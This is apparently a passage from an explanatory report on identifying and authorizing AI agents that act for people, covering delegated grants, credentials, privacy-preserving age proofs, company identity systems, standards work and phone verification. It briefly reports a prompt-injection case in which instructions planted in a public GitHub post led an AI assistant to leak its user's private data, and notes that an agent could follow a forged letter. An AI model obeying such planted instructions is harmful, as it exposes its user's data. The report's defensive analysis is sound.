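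The Decentralized Identity Foundation, an industry group, is working on the rules such grants would need. *Governance of Delegated Authority Problem Space Report*, an early draft by Bucci and Lu, distinguishes what a system can do from what it has the right to do. Bucci and Lu want a verifier to refuse whenever it can't confirm that right, even during an outage. They also note that a principal may cancel a grant just as an agent uses it, so the rules should settle in advance whether the action goes ahead.

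Organisations may also read the same grant differently. Suppose Maria's grant allows "$1,000 a month", and her agent requests $980 on 31 January and again on 1 February. A bank that counts calendar months would pay both, while one that applies the limit to any 30-day period would refuse the second. The signatures on both requests are valid, and neither bank has made a technical mistake.

*Binding Agent ID* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) proposes tying every agent to a person who is legally responsible for it. Maria's agent would check her face or another biometric before obeying her. A public blockchain would record the link between her identity contract and the agent's, and the agent's identifier would be a digest of its program. The agent would then give the bank a credential containing her permission and a mathematical proof that it is running that program for its registered user.

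This would stop a thief from swapping in different software under the same identifier. It wouldn't stop the right software from following instructions in a forged letter from the landlord, because Maria's face and the program would both be genuine. Every software update would also change the digest, so somebody would have to register the agent again. Although the blockchain needn't contain Maria's name, anyone could see which agents belong to the same identity contract. If one shop learned that the contract was hers, it could connect her to all of them.

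### Proving a fact without giving a name

Suppose Maria's agent orders wine and has to show that she is at least 18. One simple method uses repeated digests:

1. A government office knows that Maria is 34. It picks a long random secret, takes its digest, takes the digest of the result, and so on 34 times. It signs the final value and gives her wallet the secret and the signed value.
2. Her wallet applies the digest 16 times, because 34 − 18 = 16, and sends the shop the result with the signed value.
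3. The shop applies the digest another 18 times. It reaches the signed value, which proves that she is at least 18.

A 16-year-old's signed value is only 16 steps from the secret. To pass, she would need a value from two steps before the secret, and nobody can run a digest backwards. The shop can't tell how many steps came before the value it received, so it doesn't learn that Maria is 34.

But the signed value is the same every time, so two shops that compare records can tell they served the same person. To prevent this, the office could issue a batch of credentials and have the wallet use each one only once. A more general solution is a zero-knowledge proof, which lets Maria prove to the shop that she has a valid signed credential without showing the signature. Lin and colleagues describe using such proofs to show that someone is over 18 or not under sanctions.

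None of this proves that Maria ordered the wine, since her younger brother could borrow her wallet unless it checks who is using it. The delivery address may still reveal her name, and her bank needs to know which customer she is. Anonymity also makes bad behaviour harder to punish, because a shop can't ban a customer it can't recognise. A wallet could give each shop a different but permanent identifier for her, so that the shop could ban her but not track her elsewhere.

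User-held credentials do not yet work together well. Saavedra Martinez points to incompatible identifiers, formats and signatures, and proposes a gateway that would translate them all into one form. But if many verifiers shared a gateway, its owner could see a lot of their traffic, which wallets were meant to prevent.

### Company identity systems

Kalyanasundaram, who works at the identity software company WSO2, argues that companies should extend the identity systems they already use for staff to cover agents. Each agent would get its own identity and a named owner who is liable for it. Companies could record each agent's owner, model version and level of trust using SCIM, a standard for creating and deleting accounts across a company's systems. When a company retired an agent, the system would also cancel the credentials of any agents that agent had created.

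He would require stronger credentials for riskier tasks. A program that only summarises documents might use a simple shared secret, while one that moves money would need its own private key and sometimes a person's approval. He cites a 2025 demonstration in which researchers planted instructions in a public post on GitHub, a site for sharing code. An AI assistant read the post and leaked data from its user's private projects. Narrower permissions would have limited the damage even though the trick worked.

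Having the employer vouch is the most practical of the five answers for a company's own agents, because the employer can check, correct and expel them with tools it mostly has. This becomes impractical between companies, since 1,000 companies would need 499,500 agreements for each to have one with every other. Kalyanasundaram therefore turns to portable credentials and a shared registry of acceptable issuers. He leaves open who would run the registry and how to revoke a credential quickly when verifiers don't contact the issuer. Maria, who has no IT department, would still need someone else to vouch for her agent.

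### What governments and standards bodies are doing

NIST has started with companies too. Its February concept paper covers agents for office work, security and software development, and leaves out external agents from untrusted sources for now. It proposes a guide with working examples built from commercial products. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Identiverse's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*. Persona (2026), an identity-checking company, asked NIST to address consumers' agents at the same time or soon afterwards.

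NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post from 27 August, explains why customers' agents are harder to authenticate. A business has little or no control over a customer's agent, and may not be able to tell the agent from the customer if they share a password. The post concludes that people will keep sharing passwords until the secure method is also the easy one. The FIDO Alliance is looking at credentials that would tie an agent to its user, but that work is at an early stage.

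On 15 September NIST (2026) finalised guidelines on protecting identity and access tokens from misuse. *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026) continued the blog series on 27 October. NIST's cybersecurity centre, the NCCoE, has also published a summary of the comments and now accepts feedback continuously, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (the page uses "SI", for super intelligence, instead of "AI"). The page still lists a draft project description as a future step, so a finished guide is probably some way off.

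Other agencies are mostly concerned with their own systems. In August Doug Cossa, a US intelligence official, said the government had no unified way to establish agents' identities across agencies, according to PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026). Enterprise Security Tech reported that guidance from the US cybersecurity agency CISA and its partners recommends giving each agent a distinct identity and narrow privileges.

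Several groups discussed agents at the IETF's recent meeting in San Francisco, including in one session on tracing delegation. After the meeting, Flanagan (2026) asked in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?* why people want to identify agents at all, and what this means for the people behind them. The purpose affects the design, because a bank needs Maria's name to settle a dispute over her rent but not to block a bad operator.

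### When the agent telephones

A web signature travels in the headers of a web request, and an ordinary phone call has no such headers. Wendt suggests the phone-number model as a starting point at least for calls and messages. With VESPER, the bank could learn which operator holds the number, but it would still need Maria's grant. It could get the grant separately:

1. Before the call, Maria's agent sends her signed grant to the bank's website and receives a six-digit code that works once and expires in ten minutes.
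2. The agent phones the bank and reads out the code.
3. The bank's software finds the grant and checks that the call came from the number the operator registered.
4. The clerk's form accepts only changes that the grant allows.

If the call crosses an old network and loses its signature, the bank can check only the code. With 100 codes active at once, a random guess has a one in 10,000 chance of matching any of them, so the bank should allow very few attempts. For a large payment, it could also ask Maria to confirm in its app.

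The bank shouldn't accept a voice on the phone as Maria's confirmation. Khoury (2026), in *NIST Is Right*, warns that if someone fakes the original human approval, everything the agent does afterwards can look valid. Khoury works for Pindrop, which sells software to detect fake voices, but the bank can act on the warning without buying such software. It can contact Maria through a channel she has already registered.

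Phone companies may eventually offer more help. *Beyond branded calling* (Bulpin and Adwan, 2026) proposes standard software interfaces that would let businesses authenticate their calls across many networks and countries. The authors' employers, Vodafone and the caller-name company First Orion, could both profit from the idea. The interfaces would make it easier to check the identity of an agent's operator abroad, but they wouldn't show that a customer had authorized the agent.

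If Maria is new to a clinic, it can't message her through an app or call a number on file. The clinic could still let her agent book an ordinary appointment, then check her identity when she arrives. If the agent asks for her test results, the clinic should refuse until it has verified both her identity and her permission.
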